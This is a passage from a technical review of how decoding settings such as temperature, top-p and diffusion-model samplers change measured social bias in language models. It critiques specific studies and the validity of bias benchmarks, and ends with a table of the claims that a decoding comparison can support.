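Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are largely robust to temperature, but they tested only one. The total amount of bias could also stay steady while individual programs change. A reasoning model samples hundreds of tokens of thinking before it writes any code, and biased thinking was more likely to lead to biased code. Even if the code is nearly certain once the thinking is complete, two runs can sample different thinking and produce different programs. Researchers could check this by counting how many tasks switch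 between biased and unbiased code when the temperature changes.

The results of *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* are much less stable. The researchers generated five programs for each of 343 tasks at each temperature. They ran each program on imaginary people who differed in only one attribute, such as religion, and counted the program as biased if its results differed. The table shows the percentage of biased programs.

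| Model | T = 1.0 | T = 0.8 | T = 0.6 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-70B | 28.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 62.6 | 65.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.6 | 60.3 | 64.4 | 67.7 | 69.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.7 | 44.4 | 42.7 | 41.2 | 38.6 |
| codechat-bison | 40.1 | 35.5 | 28.1 | 21.8 | 19.4 |

As the temperature fell, bias more than doubled in CodeLlama and halved in Google's codechat-bison. Noise can't explain these changes, which would be about ten and six standard errors from zero even if the five programs for each task were identical, leaving only 343 independent results. Broken code can't explain them either, because over 95% of programs ran under every setting. The most likely explanation is that, as in the toy example, a lower temperature favours whatever output is already most probable. For CodeLlama, that would usually be a program with a discriminatory rule, and for codechat-bison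 a program without one.

An overall rate can also hide opposite trends. When the temperature fell from 1.0 to 0.2, the share of GPT-3.5's programs that discriminated by gender dropped from 20.9% to 15.2%, while the share that discriminated by employment status rose from 33.2% to 40.1%.

Some numbers in the table's middle columns are unreliable. At T = 0.4, the printed rate of age bias for codechat-bison is 27.0%, higher than its overall rate of 21.8%. Any program with age bias should also count towards the overall rate, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. Claude 3 Haiku has a similar problem at T = 0.6. The models are also old, dating from 2023 and 2024. Still, the table shows that chat training doesn't guarantee that decoding will have only a small effect.

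### Game characters and agreement ratings

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRGAMER*, had models play characters in video games. The model offers another character a discount, divides 100 action points among teammates, or chooses whether to cooperate with a rival, raid it or leave it alone. The prompts vary the characters' occupation, race, age or nationality. The fairness score is

score = 1 / (1 + log(1 + spread / size)),

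where spread measures how much the decisions vary between combinations of groups, and size is the magnitude of the average decision. A score of 1 means that the model treats every combination alike.

Raising DeepSeek-V3.2's temperature from 0 to 1 improved its score by at most about 5%, with the largest gain in the contests between rivals. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the score by up to 10%.

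The formula understates the effect of temperature. If the score rises from 0.61 to 0.66, which is near DeepSeek's level in the contests, spread / size falls from about 0.90 to 0.67, a reduction of about a quarter in unequal treatment. The design may also reduce the effect. The main experiments used top-p at 0.7, and if the temperature test did too, any option with a probability of at least 0.7 would always be chosen. Each decision is also an average of ten responses, so random noise inflates the spread at T = 1, as it inflates the distances discussed earlier, while at T = 0 there is almost no noise.

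The direction of the effect fits the second prompt of the toy example, where greedy decoding widened the gap from 0.20 to 1.

In the study of Nepali stereotypes mentioned earlier, Pandey and Chhetri (2026) tested seven chat models in two ways. They first asked each model to rate, from 0 to 100, how much it agreed with a stereotype and with a contrary statement, and called the pair biased if the stereotype got the higher rating. The share of biased pairs rose from 0.364 to 0.414 as p went from 0.3 to 0.85, then stayed there up to 1.0. The share also rose from 0.36 to 0.43 as the temperature went from 0 to 1.

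Pandey and Chhetri conclude that more random decoding amplifies explicit bias, but random ratings alone could cause this rise. If a model picked its ratings at random, the stereotype would win nearly half the time. Noise therefore pushes a rate of 36% towards 50%, even if the model favours stereotypes no more than before. The average margin by which the stereotype won also grew, from 25 to 27 points, but noise increases that too, because the average includes only pairs that the stereotype won. Asking each question many times and comparing the average ratings would separate the two explanations.

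They also gave the models the first six tokens of a stereotyped sentence and let them finish it. The share of completions labelled stereotypical stayed between 0.740 and 0.755 at all temperatures. This stability may come from the scorer. Under the stated rule, a completion counts as stereotypical only if its word overlap with the original sentence exceeds 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the average overlap was 0.22, so at most 32% of completions could exceed 0.7, and the published rates must come from a different rule. If a completion only has to be closer to the stereotype than to the contrary statement, words carried over from the opening could decide the result under any decoding setting.

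### Stable answers that depend on the wording

Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, which can make a model's opinions look more settled than they are. Debevc and colleagues gave the 62-statement Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 chat models, using 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other prompt features. They read the probability of each answer directly and calculated the effect of temperatures from 0 to 2, which avoids the noise of sampling.

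As with prompts in a bias test, the variance of the answers is the sum of the average variance within each wording and the variance between wordings. Suppose a model agrees with a statement with probability 0.6 under half the wordings and 0.4 under the other half, where agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as 0. At T = 1, the variance is 0.24 within each wording and 0.01 between wordings. Under greedy decoding, the model always agrees under the first half of the wordings and never under the second, so the variance is 0 within each wording and 0.25 between wordings. The total is 0.25 in both cases.

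In the four largest models that Debevc and colleagues tested, the total uncertainty stayed roughly flat as the temperature changed, but its main source shifted from random variation at high temperatures to the prompt's wording at low ones. Repeating a greedy test with a single prompt would therefore miss most of the uncertainty. A study that uses greedy decoding needs many wordings for the same reason that it needs many templates.

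Gemma's results changed little with temperature, which suggests that its probabilities were already close to 0 or 1. Qwen's results changed much more, so its probabilities were more spread out. Although both are recent families of chat models, a result for one may not hold for the other.

### The extra choice in diffusion models

Because a diffusion language model fills in blanks instead of writing from left to right, its sampler has to choose positions as well as words. Che and colleagues studied how this affects the gender of characters in stories by two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. They asked for short stories about 60 occupations, using three prompts for each occupation and generating 20 stories per prompt. Each story has 96 tokens, and the sampler writes them two at a time in 48 steps:

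1. The model computes a probability distribution for every blank.
2. The sampler draws a token for every blank.
3. The sampler keeps two of these tokens and turns the rest back into blanks.

LLaDA's default sampler draws a token for each blank position, keeps the drawn tokens that had the highest probability, and leaves the other positions blank to be drawn again. Suppose that the model gives "he" 60% and "she" 40% at some position. The sampler is less likely to keep "she" if it draws it than "he" if it draws that, and if it doesn't keep "she", it may draw "he" next time. In one real step, a position where the sampler had drawn "She" ranked 25th of 28. It would have ranked third if the sampler had ranked positions by the probability of their most probable token, regardless of which token it had drawn.

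Che and colleagues call rules like LLaDA's "peeking", because the sampler looks at the drawn token before deciding whether to keep it. The effect on the odds of the more probable word is

odds in the text = (odds in the model)^(1/T) × Γ,

where Γ is the rate at which the sampler keeps the more probable word, divided by the rate at which it keeps the less probable one. A rule that ignores the drawn tokens has Γ = 1. Che and colleagues prove that Γ is at least 1 for peeking rules, assuming that the model's probabilities for this position don't change while the sampler fills in others. They measured about 2.3 for LLaDA, which at T = 1 would turn a 40% chance of "she" into 22%.

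Dream offers an optional peeking rule, which ranks tokens by probabilities that the temperature has already sharpened. Γ for this rule was about 50, with a 95% interval from 21 to 185. Dream's example code uses a different rule that doesn't peek. Two diffusion models run with their usual settings can therefore differ in bias because one uses a peeking rule and the other doesn't, a detail that studies rarely report.

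### Separating the model's own probability from the sampler's effect

In a left-to-right model, measuring the baseline takes many stories from reference sampling. Che and colleagues found a shortcut for diffusion models, which compute a distribution for every position at once. They run the model a single time on a page of blanks and find the position near the start where a gendered pronoun is most probable. There they calculate

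belief = P(female pronouns) / [P(female pronouns) + P(male pronouns)].

For a story about a manager, LLaDA's belief that the main character is a woman is 66%.

To check the shortcut, they generated 120 stories for each of 60 prompts, sampling from the model's distribution with one token per step, T = 1 and no truncation. They compared these with a version of the belief that covers all the pronouns in a story. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual shares of female pronouns was 0.97 for LLaDA and 0.95 for Dream, although the predictions were 2.6 points too high on average. The stories took 11,520 model runs per prompt, compared with one for the shortcut.

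The next step compares the beliefs with the stories that a sampler actually produces:

log odds of a female main character = α + β × log odds of the belief.

A sampler that matches the model's probabilities has a slope β of 1 and a shift α of 0. A slope above 1 exaggerates the share of whichever gender the model gives a higher probability for an occupation, and a negative shift moves the output for all occupations towards men. LLaDA's default sampler had a slope of 1.80 and a shift of −0.79 at a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.9.

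| Model's belief that the character is a woman | Share of women with β = 1.80 only | Share with β = 1.80 and α = −0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 31% |
| 80% | 92% | 85% |

Only 21% of the managers LLaDA generated were women, compared with 66% in the model's belief. This is the most striking result for a single occupation, but it isn't typical, since the fitted line predicts about 60% women at that belief. Amplification of the majority can't explain it, because women were the majority in the model's belief and a slope above 1 should have produced more of them.

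The shift towards men comes from the words the sampler fills in before it fills in the pronoun. Samplers that fill in the most certain positions first tend to produce a context that makes a man more likely. When the model gave men and women nearly equal probability, the share of women was about 14 percentage points below half with LLaDA's default sampler, whereas filling in positions in random order produced no such shift.

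Che and colleagues tested this explanation by stopping stories just before the first gendered word and finishing all of them in random order. Among prompts with balanced beliefs, 69% of the stories begun by filling the most certain positions first ended up with a male character, compared with 49% of those begun in random order. The 95% interval for the difference is 7 to 29 points. They ran this test only on LLaDA. Dream moved towards men even in random order, so the explanation may not fully account for its shift.

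The shift gets larger when the model generates more tokens per step to save time. On balanced prompts, LLaDA's share of male characters rose from 55% with one token per step to 80% with four. The number of tokens per step therefore belongs in the description of the decoding setting, even though it may look like it only affects speed.

**The role of temperature.** Peeking accounts for about 0.28 of the slope of 1.80, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.51. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens probabilities in any model, and a version of LLaDA's sampler that didn't peek still had a slope of 1.53. The next table shows results at different temperatures without truncation. The last column gives the fluency of the stories written without peeking, on a scale from 1 to 5.

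| Temperature | Slope with peeking | Slope without peeking | Fluency without peeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.00 | 1.81 | 3.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.44 | 3.16 |
| 0.7 | 1.78 | 1.16 | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.73 | 0.76 | 1.72 |
| 1.3 | 1.43 | 0.57 | 1.01 |

Without peeking, the slope crosses 1 between T = 0.7 and T = 1. With peeking, it never comes close to 1, so users can't remove the exaggeration by raising the temperature. The comparison at T = 1 is less reliable than it looks because the text written without peeking was very poor, with 87% of stories containing Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. The slope of 0.76 in that row is also partly due to writing two tokens per step, since it was 1.01 with one token per step.

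**Opinions and pronouns.** Che and colleagues also used this method with 250 questions from an international opinion survey, which they asked both models at T = 1. With peeking, the entropy of the answers was less than half that of the models' own distributions. LLaDA gave the same answer almost every time to 13.6% of the questions, although its own distribution was much more evenly divided. Without peeking, this happened for 2.8%.

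For people who use the pronoun "xe", the problem lies in the model itself. LLaDA gave wrong pronouns a probability of 96%, and the pronoun in the stories was wrong in 95% of cases, so switching between ordinary samplers could not fix the problem.

### Fork-First Sampling

If the trouble is that other words settle a character's gender by accident, a sampler can settle the gender first. Che and colleagues call this Fork-First Sampling, where the fork is the point at which a story becomes about a woman or a man:

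1. Run the model once on the blank page and read its belief.
2. Draw a gender at random, using either the belief or a chosen target such as equal shares.
3. Write "she", "he" or "they" at the early position where a pronoun is most likely to be the subject of a sentence.
4. Let any ordinary sampler fill in the rest.

If the model's expected number of gendered pronouns in the whole text is below 0.5, the method does nothing. The extra run adds about 2% to the computation for a 48-step story.

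When gender was drawn according to the model's belief, the slope was 1.04 for LLaDA and 1.05 for Dream, close to the ideal of 1. When the target was equal numbers of women and men, LLaDA came within 0.6 points and Dream within 1.4. At least 98% of stories kept the chosen gender to the end. Fluency was 0.42 points higher for LLaDA and 0.28 points higher for Dream than with their peeking samplers.

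Asking for a woman in the prompt also produces the right share of women, but it changes the stories in other ways. LLaDA's fluency fell by 0.55 points, and the share of stories that remarked on the character's gender as unusual rose from 0.3% to 3.4%. With this prompt, one story about a mechanic mostly repeated the sentence "She was a woman mechanic". Choosing the pronoun in advance left the share of stories with such remarks at 0.3%.

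The method controls who appears in a story but not how the story portrays them. It also works only when a single word determines the choice, so it can't handle a choice that depends on a name spread over several tokens. Che and colleagues tested it mainly on female and male characters, in English, with American occupations. In a separate test with people's stated pronouns, writing the correct pronoun first lowered LLaDA's error rate on later pronouns only from 95% to 58% for "xe".

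Choosing which distribution to draw from is a moral decision. Drawing from the model's belief reproduces its strong stereotypes. The rank correlation between the belief and the real share of women in each American occupation was 0.80 for LLaDA and 0.76 for Dream. Drawing from equal shares removes the stereotype but requires someone to decide that equality is the right target. The same method can impose a skewed target, so Che and colleagues recommend that users disclose their target.

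### A left-to-right model for comparison

Che and colleagues gave the same occupation prompts to Qwen2.5-7B, the left-to-right chat model. Its share of female main characters was 78.6% under reference sampling, 79.3% at T = 0.7, 80.5% at T = 0.5 with top-p at 0.9, and 81.7% under greedy decoding. This 3.1-point increase seems to confirm that decoding matters little in such a model.

This comparison is weaker than the slope test because an average over all occupations can stay almost constant while every occupation becomes more stereotyped. Suppose a model makes the character a woman 90% of the time in eight of ten occupations and 33% of the time in the other two. The average is 78.6%, as in Qwen. If a single token decided the gender, greedy decoding would make every character a woman in the first eight occupations and a man in the other two. The average would rise only 1.4 points, to 80%,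 but gender would no longer vary within any occupation.

The change of 3.1 points is also only about as large as the sampling error. Greedy decoding produces one story for each of the 180 prompts, so its share has a standard error of about 3 points.

Che and colleagues report no slope for Qwen. Researchers could estimate one by using each occupation's share of women under reference sampling as the belief. They would need many more than 60 stories per occupation, because noise in the estimated beliefs flattens the estimated slope. They could then compare Qwen with LLaDA at the same temperature and top-p to see how much of LLaDA's slope of 1.80 also appears in a left-to-right model.

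## What a result on a prompt benchmark does and does not establish

Suppose a study finds a smaller gap between women and men under top-p at 0.9 than under top-k at 40. A company that switches to top-p because of this result, hoping for a fairer product, relies on four further assumptions:

1. The gap is also smaller on other prompts about women and men.
2. A smaller gap in the scores means less of the harm they stand for.
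3. A result for short continuations carries over to the tasks people use the product for.
4. The company's model responds to the setting in the same way as the model in the study.

If each of the four assumptions independently had an 80% chance of being true, there would be only a 41% chance that all four were true. Most of the evidence on these assumptions comes from studies that compare models, not decoding settings, so it is only indirectly relevant to the company's decision.

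### Stories and multiple-choice questions

Changing the task can change which model looks most biased. Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, tested ten chat models on two versions of the same scenes. The first version came from BBQ, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions. Many BBQ items pair a description of two people from different groups with a question that the description doesn't answer. In one, a man and a woman have both dropped out of graduate school, and the question is who decided to pursue a different career. The correct answer is "unknown".

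For the second version, Jin and colleagues turned the scenes into story openings by adding that "one" of the two people plans to marry and adopt children while "the other" has a new job opportunity. The model then continued each opening, and GPT-4 identified which person in the story was "one" and which was "the other". They ran each opening twice, with the two people in opposite orders, so a model that matched "one" to the first person both times counted as neutral.

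In both versions, the bias score is the share of stereotyped outcomes minus the share of outcomes that reverse the stereotype. Every model's stories leaned towards the stereotype, by 10 to 18 points in English and 13 to 25 in Korean. But a model's score on the questions did not predict its score on the stories. The regression coefficient linking them was 0.015 in English (p = 0.83) and −0.102 in Korean (p = 0.048), whereas agreement would have made it clearly positive. Within a family of models, the more capable ones tended to show less bias in the questions and more in the stories. Ten models are too few to establish that one score falls as the other rises, but nothing in the data suggests that one test can replace the other.

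The models' bias rankings also differed between languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest bias of the ten models in English stories and the second highest in Korean ones. The rank correlation between the English and Korean scores across all ten was only 0.19. Language may not be the only cause, because the Korean set includes some scenes that the English set doesn't, and Claude's English score varied widely between runs.

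### Other prompts about the same group

Different prompt sets can give different results even when the task stays the same. In *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?*, Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2024) compared BOLD, HONEST and HolisticBias on ten base models, including GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. For all three sets, they measured bias by how much toxicity varied between groups. The correlation between prompt sets was only 0.3 for gender and 0.18 for religion. Some difference is reasonable because HolisticBias covers a wider range of identities. Its gender prompts include transgender and nonbinary people, for example, while BOLD's are about actors and actresses.

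Zayed and colleagues then raised the correlations to 0.90 and 0.98. They had three chat models paraphrase the prompts, which gave 15 new versions of each set, and searched for the combinations of versions that agreed best. The higher correlations are weak evidence that the prompt sets measure the same thing. There are 6,435 ways to choose seven versions out of 15, and with only ten models to rank, some combinations from two prompt sets will agree closely by chance. Adding paraphrases without selecting them did not produce the same gain. A fairer test would select the combinations using some models and measure agreement on others.

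Low agreement between prompt sets about how models rank doesn't prove that decoding effects fail to transfer between them. Two prompt sets could rank ten models in completely different orders while a lower temperature widened the gap on both. There is little direct evidence on this, but the GPT-3 results described earlier give some reason to doubt that the effects transfer, since a lower temperature raised the toxicity ratio on HONEST but not on BOLD.

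Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, measured how much the form of a question affects answers when its content stays fixed. They tested eight chat models on 200 stereotyped statements. When they asked whether the models agreed with each statement, using five equivalent wordings at temperature 0, 17.1% of the answers changed at least once. Part of this was ordinary instability, because sending the same request three times changed 6.3% of answers, while using three different wordings changed an average of 10.5%. Task format had a larger effect on comparisons between models. Turning the same statements into four kinds of task reversed the order of 9 of the 28 pairs of models, and in five of those pairs the 95% intervals lay on opposite sides of zero.

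Their data also suggest a way to improve accuracy without collecting more answers. With 200 answers per model, a study that used a single template missed the average over all 360 templates by 10.6 points. Drawing the 200 answers at random from all templates cut the error to 1.9 points and reduced the share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order from 20.6% to 4.8%. A decoding study can probably improve its accuracy in the same way by spreading its texts over many kinds of prompt. However, the error was measured against an average over the researchers' own templates, so covering them better doesn't guarantee a better estimate of bias in use.

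### Whether the score tracks the harm

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks and called for developers to do more to establish construct validity.

Some doubts concern individual test items. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined four benchmarks built from pairs of contrasting sentences (StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender) and catalogued pitfalls that threaten their validity as measures of stereotyping. According to Zayed and colleagues, StereoSet's problems include faulty logic and grammar. If one sentence of a pair is ungrammatical, a model may assign the other a higher probability for that reason alone.

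*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that people may read some stereotypes as neutral or positive, such as "Asians are good at math". It also criticises StereoSet's uneven coverage. Suppose nine in ten items concern race and the rest religion. If a change of decoding algorithm lowers the rate of stereotyped answers from 60% to 50% for race but raises it from 60% to 80% for religion, the overall rate falls to 53%. The model then looks fairer, although it stereotypes religious groups more often than before.

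In their original form, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs compare the probabilities that a model assigns to ready-made sentences. The model doesn't generate any text, so its score is the same under every decoding setting and can't be used to detect an effect of decoding. The score can still help describe the model itself.

BBQ has a different problem. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 chat models on 56 benchmarks, all at temperature 1, and compared how 48 of them ranked the models. Tests of the same concept should agree with each other, and less with tests of other concepts. Bias benchmarks often failed this check, with some correlations near or below zero. Model rankings for race bias and gender bias on one benchmark were more alike than rankings for gender bias on two different benchmarks.

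BBQ accuracy, the share of correct answers, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. The difference in average correlation was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This is because wrong answers can come from poor reasoning as well as prejudice. For example, when told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asked who is strong, a model may answer "John" for either reason. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

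The same confusion can make decoding appear to change bias when it doesn't. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives "unknown" a probability of 90% and each of the two people 5%. At a temperature of 2, these become 68%, 16% and 16%. Accuracy falls by 22 points, although the model still favours neither person. A decoding study that uses BBQ should therefore report the bias score, which is zero at both temperatures in this example.

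A forced choice can also misrepresent what a reader would take from the full answer. Gan and colleagues required models to choose an option and explain it. In 31.2% of 7,959 responses, the choice matched the stereotype but the explanation did not endorse it, according to a panel of judging models. The reverse happened in 3.0%. A study that records only the choice would count the 31.2% as biased, though neither the choice nor the explanation is necessarily the true measure of bias.

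### Realistic tasks and other models

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, asked whether standard tests predict bias in the kind of text people request. They tested three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM on links between gender and occupation. For the standard tests, which they call trick tests, they read the model's probabilities directly. One test compared the total probability of male and female next words after an opening such as "accountant is". For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and reading exercises for people learning English. Each task covered 40 occupations, with 30 texts per occupation from each Llama model and 64 from each Flan-PaLM model.

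Lum, Anthis and colleagues measured how far each occupation was from an even gender split, how far the model favoured men overall, and how closely it followed stereotypes. The 13-billion-parameter Llama was the least biased of the three Llama models on every trick test, but in only two of the nine combinations of measure and realistic task. A model picked at random from the three would be the least biased in three of the nine on average. The version published in 2025 reports no significant correlation between the trick tests and the longer texts from the realistic tasks.

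Results from the realistic tasks didn't agree with each other either, so a company that replaced a trick test with bedtime stories wouldn't learn much about bias in its language exercises. It would need to test each use separately.

Some of the disagreement may be an artefact of measurement. The story measure uses absolute differences, so with 30 stories per occupation, a model that makes half its characters women in the long run would still appear to be about 0.15 away from an even split, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trick test would give that model zero because it reads the probabilities without sampling. Decoding may also contribute, since the stories pass through a sampler and the next-word probabilities don't. Running the stories under both reference sampling and the product's own setting would show how much of the disagreement comes from the sampler.

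A model's decisions about people can also be biased in a different direction from its text. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models judge job, loan and university applications. They changed one attribute at a time, for example by changing "Neil" to "Neila", and compared how often the models accepted each version. They looked for biases that rarely appeared in the models' explanations of their decisions. In hiring, the effects were 3 to 5 percentage points. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race effects favoured applicants with names or details associated with Black people.

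This doesn't contradict the older findings of demeaning text about women and Black people, because the models and tasks were different. But it shows why nobody should infer a hiring bias from a gap in sentence continuations. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean a systematic shift in decisions, and they caution that whether a shift is unfair depends on the task. Their method would suit a decoding study, which could run the same pairs of applications through a model under two decoding settings and compare the shifts.

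The final assumption is that a result carries over to another model. The coding results in the previous section cast doubt on this, because lowering the temperature raised bias in one model and reduced it in another. Desai and colleagues found similar relationships between benchmarks in models released before and after October 2024, which suggests that the tests' weaknesses persist across model generations. Their finding does not suggest that the effects of decoding also persist, so a company that replaces its model should repeat the comparison.

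### The case for cheap tests

Prompt benchmarks can still be useful. Desai and colleagues point out that weak agreement between measures may reflect a concept with several parts, and give the example of the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs that need not rise and fall together. Demeaning descriptions, missing characters and unequal hiring rates may likewise be separate problems that are all called bias. Some benchmarks also pass the validity tests. OR-Bench, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, correlated far more strongly with other tests of needless refusal than with tests of reasoning or knowledge.

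Defenders can also argue that a quick, controlled test can reveal a problem even if it can't show that there is none. If "the woman worked as a" often leads to "prostitute" under some setting and "the man worked as a" doesn't, the company has found a problem without knowing how its customers phrase their requests. Such tests also take little compute. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on H200 graphics processors, which is under half an hour for each combination of open model and benchmark. A company can run a test this quick on every new setting before release, which it can't do with a study of real users.

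This argument is sound, but it supports fewer conclusions than people may want from a decoding study. A few bad texts are enough to show that a setting can produce demeaning text about women, but not that another setting is fairer, because that depends on how often each kind of prompt occurs in use. A contrived prompt can also expose a problem that no customer will meet. A test on which nearly every model does well may fail to reveal a difference between settings. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks for this reason, including one on stereotypes, and researchers who used them to compare decoding settings might wrongly conclude that the setting doesn't matter.

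### What a controlled comparison of settings adds

A decoding study can isolate the cause of a difference in bias more easily than the model comparisons above. Models differ in training data, size and design, any of which could explain the difference. A decoding study can keep the model, prompts and scorer the same and change only the decoding setting. If the bias gap then changes by more than sampling noise allows, the change of setting caused it, at least on that benchmark.

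Some flaws in the benchmark cancel out when two decoding settings are compared. If a badly written template adds 5 points to the gap under both settings, subtracting one gap from the other removes those 5 points. Flaws whose effect depends on the setting remain, such as a scorer that mistakes gibberish for hostility, or a question the model gets wrong more often at high temperatures. The measured effect also includes everything the setting changes, so top-p might narrow a gap only because it makes the texts shorter. The claim that top-p narrowed the gap would still be true, but it would be misleading as an explanation of how top-p works.

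The advantage weakens when researchers search for the best setting and report its score from the same data. Suppose that 40 settings all have a true gap of 10 points, and that each estimate has a standard error of 3.5 points, with independent errors. The smallest of the 40 estimates will be about 2.4 points on average, so the best-scoring setting will seem to have removed about three quarters of the gap even though it removed none of it. Estimates based on the same prompts tend to have correlated errors, which makes this effect smaller but doesn't eliminate it. Researchers can eliminate it by testing the chosen setting on new prompts.

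A decoding setting can show a small gap between groups because it makes every text bland, repetitive or equally negative. Testing it on new prompts won't reveal this. Detecting it requires checking each group's score separately, as well as the quality and variety of the text.

### Choosing a decoding setting to reduce bias

Changing the decoding setting is an attractive way to reduce bias because it is fast and reversible. It needs no retraining or access to the training data, and a company can use different settings for different products. It is also the most direct solution when the sampler adds to the bias, as LLaDA's default sampler does.

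The main objection to reducing bias through decoding is that the model's own probabilities stay the same. A low temperature may keep an unlikely demeaning continuation from appearing, but the continuation can return when someone raises the temperature to get more variety. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, though customers of a hosted model may not be able to.

Temperature and truncation affect every token the model generates, so a value that a company picks for its effect on gender bias also changes how the model does arithmetic or writes poetry. They can also help one group and harm another, as lower temperatures did in code generated by GPT-3.5. Akyürek and colleagues doubt that a reduction in bias at one text length will hold at others, and point out that developers often can't control how users phrase their prompts.

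The case for changing the decoding method to reduce bias is strongest in two situations. In the first, the gap is larger than under reference sampling, so decoding is part of the cause. In the second, the developer of a narrow product, such as a bedtime-story app, can test the real prompts at full length with the real model. Even for such a product, a method that targets the harm directly, such as specifying a character's gender before the story begins, will usually be easier to justify than a new temperature. For a general-purpose assistant, it makes more sense to choose the decoding setting for text quality and reject any setting that bias tests show clearly makes things worse for some group.

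### Claims that a decoding comparison can support

The table assumes a well-designed study in which setting A had a smaller gap than setting B on one prompt benchmark.

| Claim | Supported? | Reason, or further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Switching from B to A reduced the measured gap on this benchmark | Yes | The interval for the change in gap excludes zero, and the researchers didn't pick A from the same data |
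| B can produce demeaning text about a group | Yes | Human readers confirm that the texts demean the group |
| A's truncation rule, and not its lower variety, reduced the gap | With further evidence | Comparisons at equal entropy over a range of values |
| A reduces the gap on other prompts | With further evidence | Several new kinds of prompt that played no part in choosing A |
| A reduces the harm as well as the score | With further evidence | Human labels for every group and setting, each group's level, and the quality of the text |
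| A is fairer in a particular product | With further evidence | The product's own model, typical requests and full-length outputs |
| A will be fairer in the product's next model | With further evidence | A repeat of the comparison on that model |
| A is fairer than B in general | No | The direction of the effect varies with the prompt, the group and the model |
| The model is unbiased under A | No | Prompts outside the benchmark may still reveal bias |
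| A made the model itself less biased | No | Decoding leaves the model's probabilities unchanged |
| A smaller gap is morally better | No | The gap may have closed because one group's treatment got worse, and judging that takes a moral argument |
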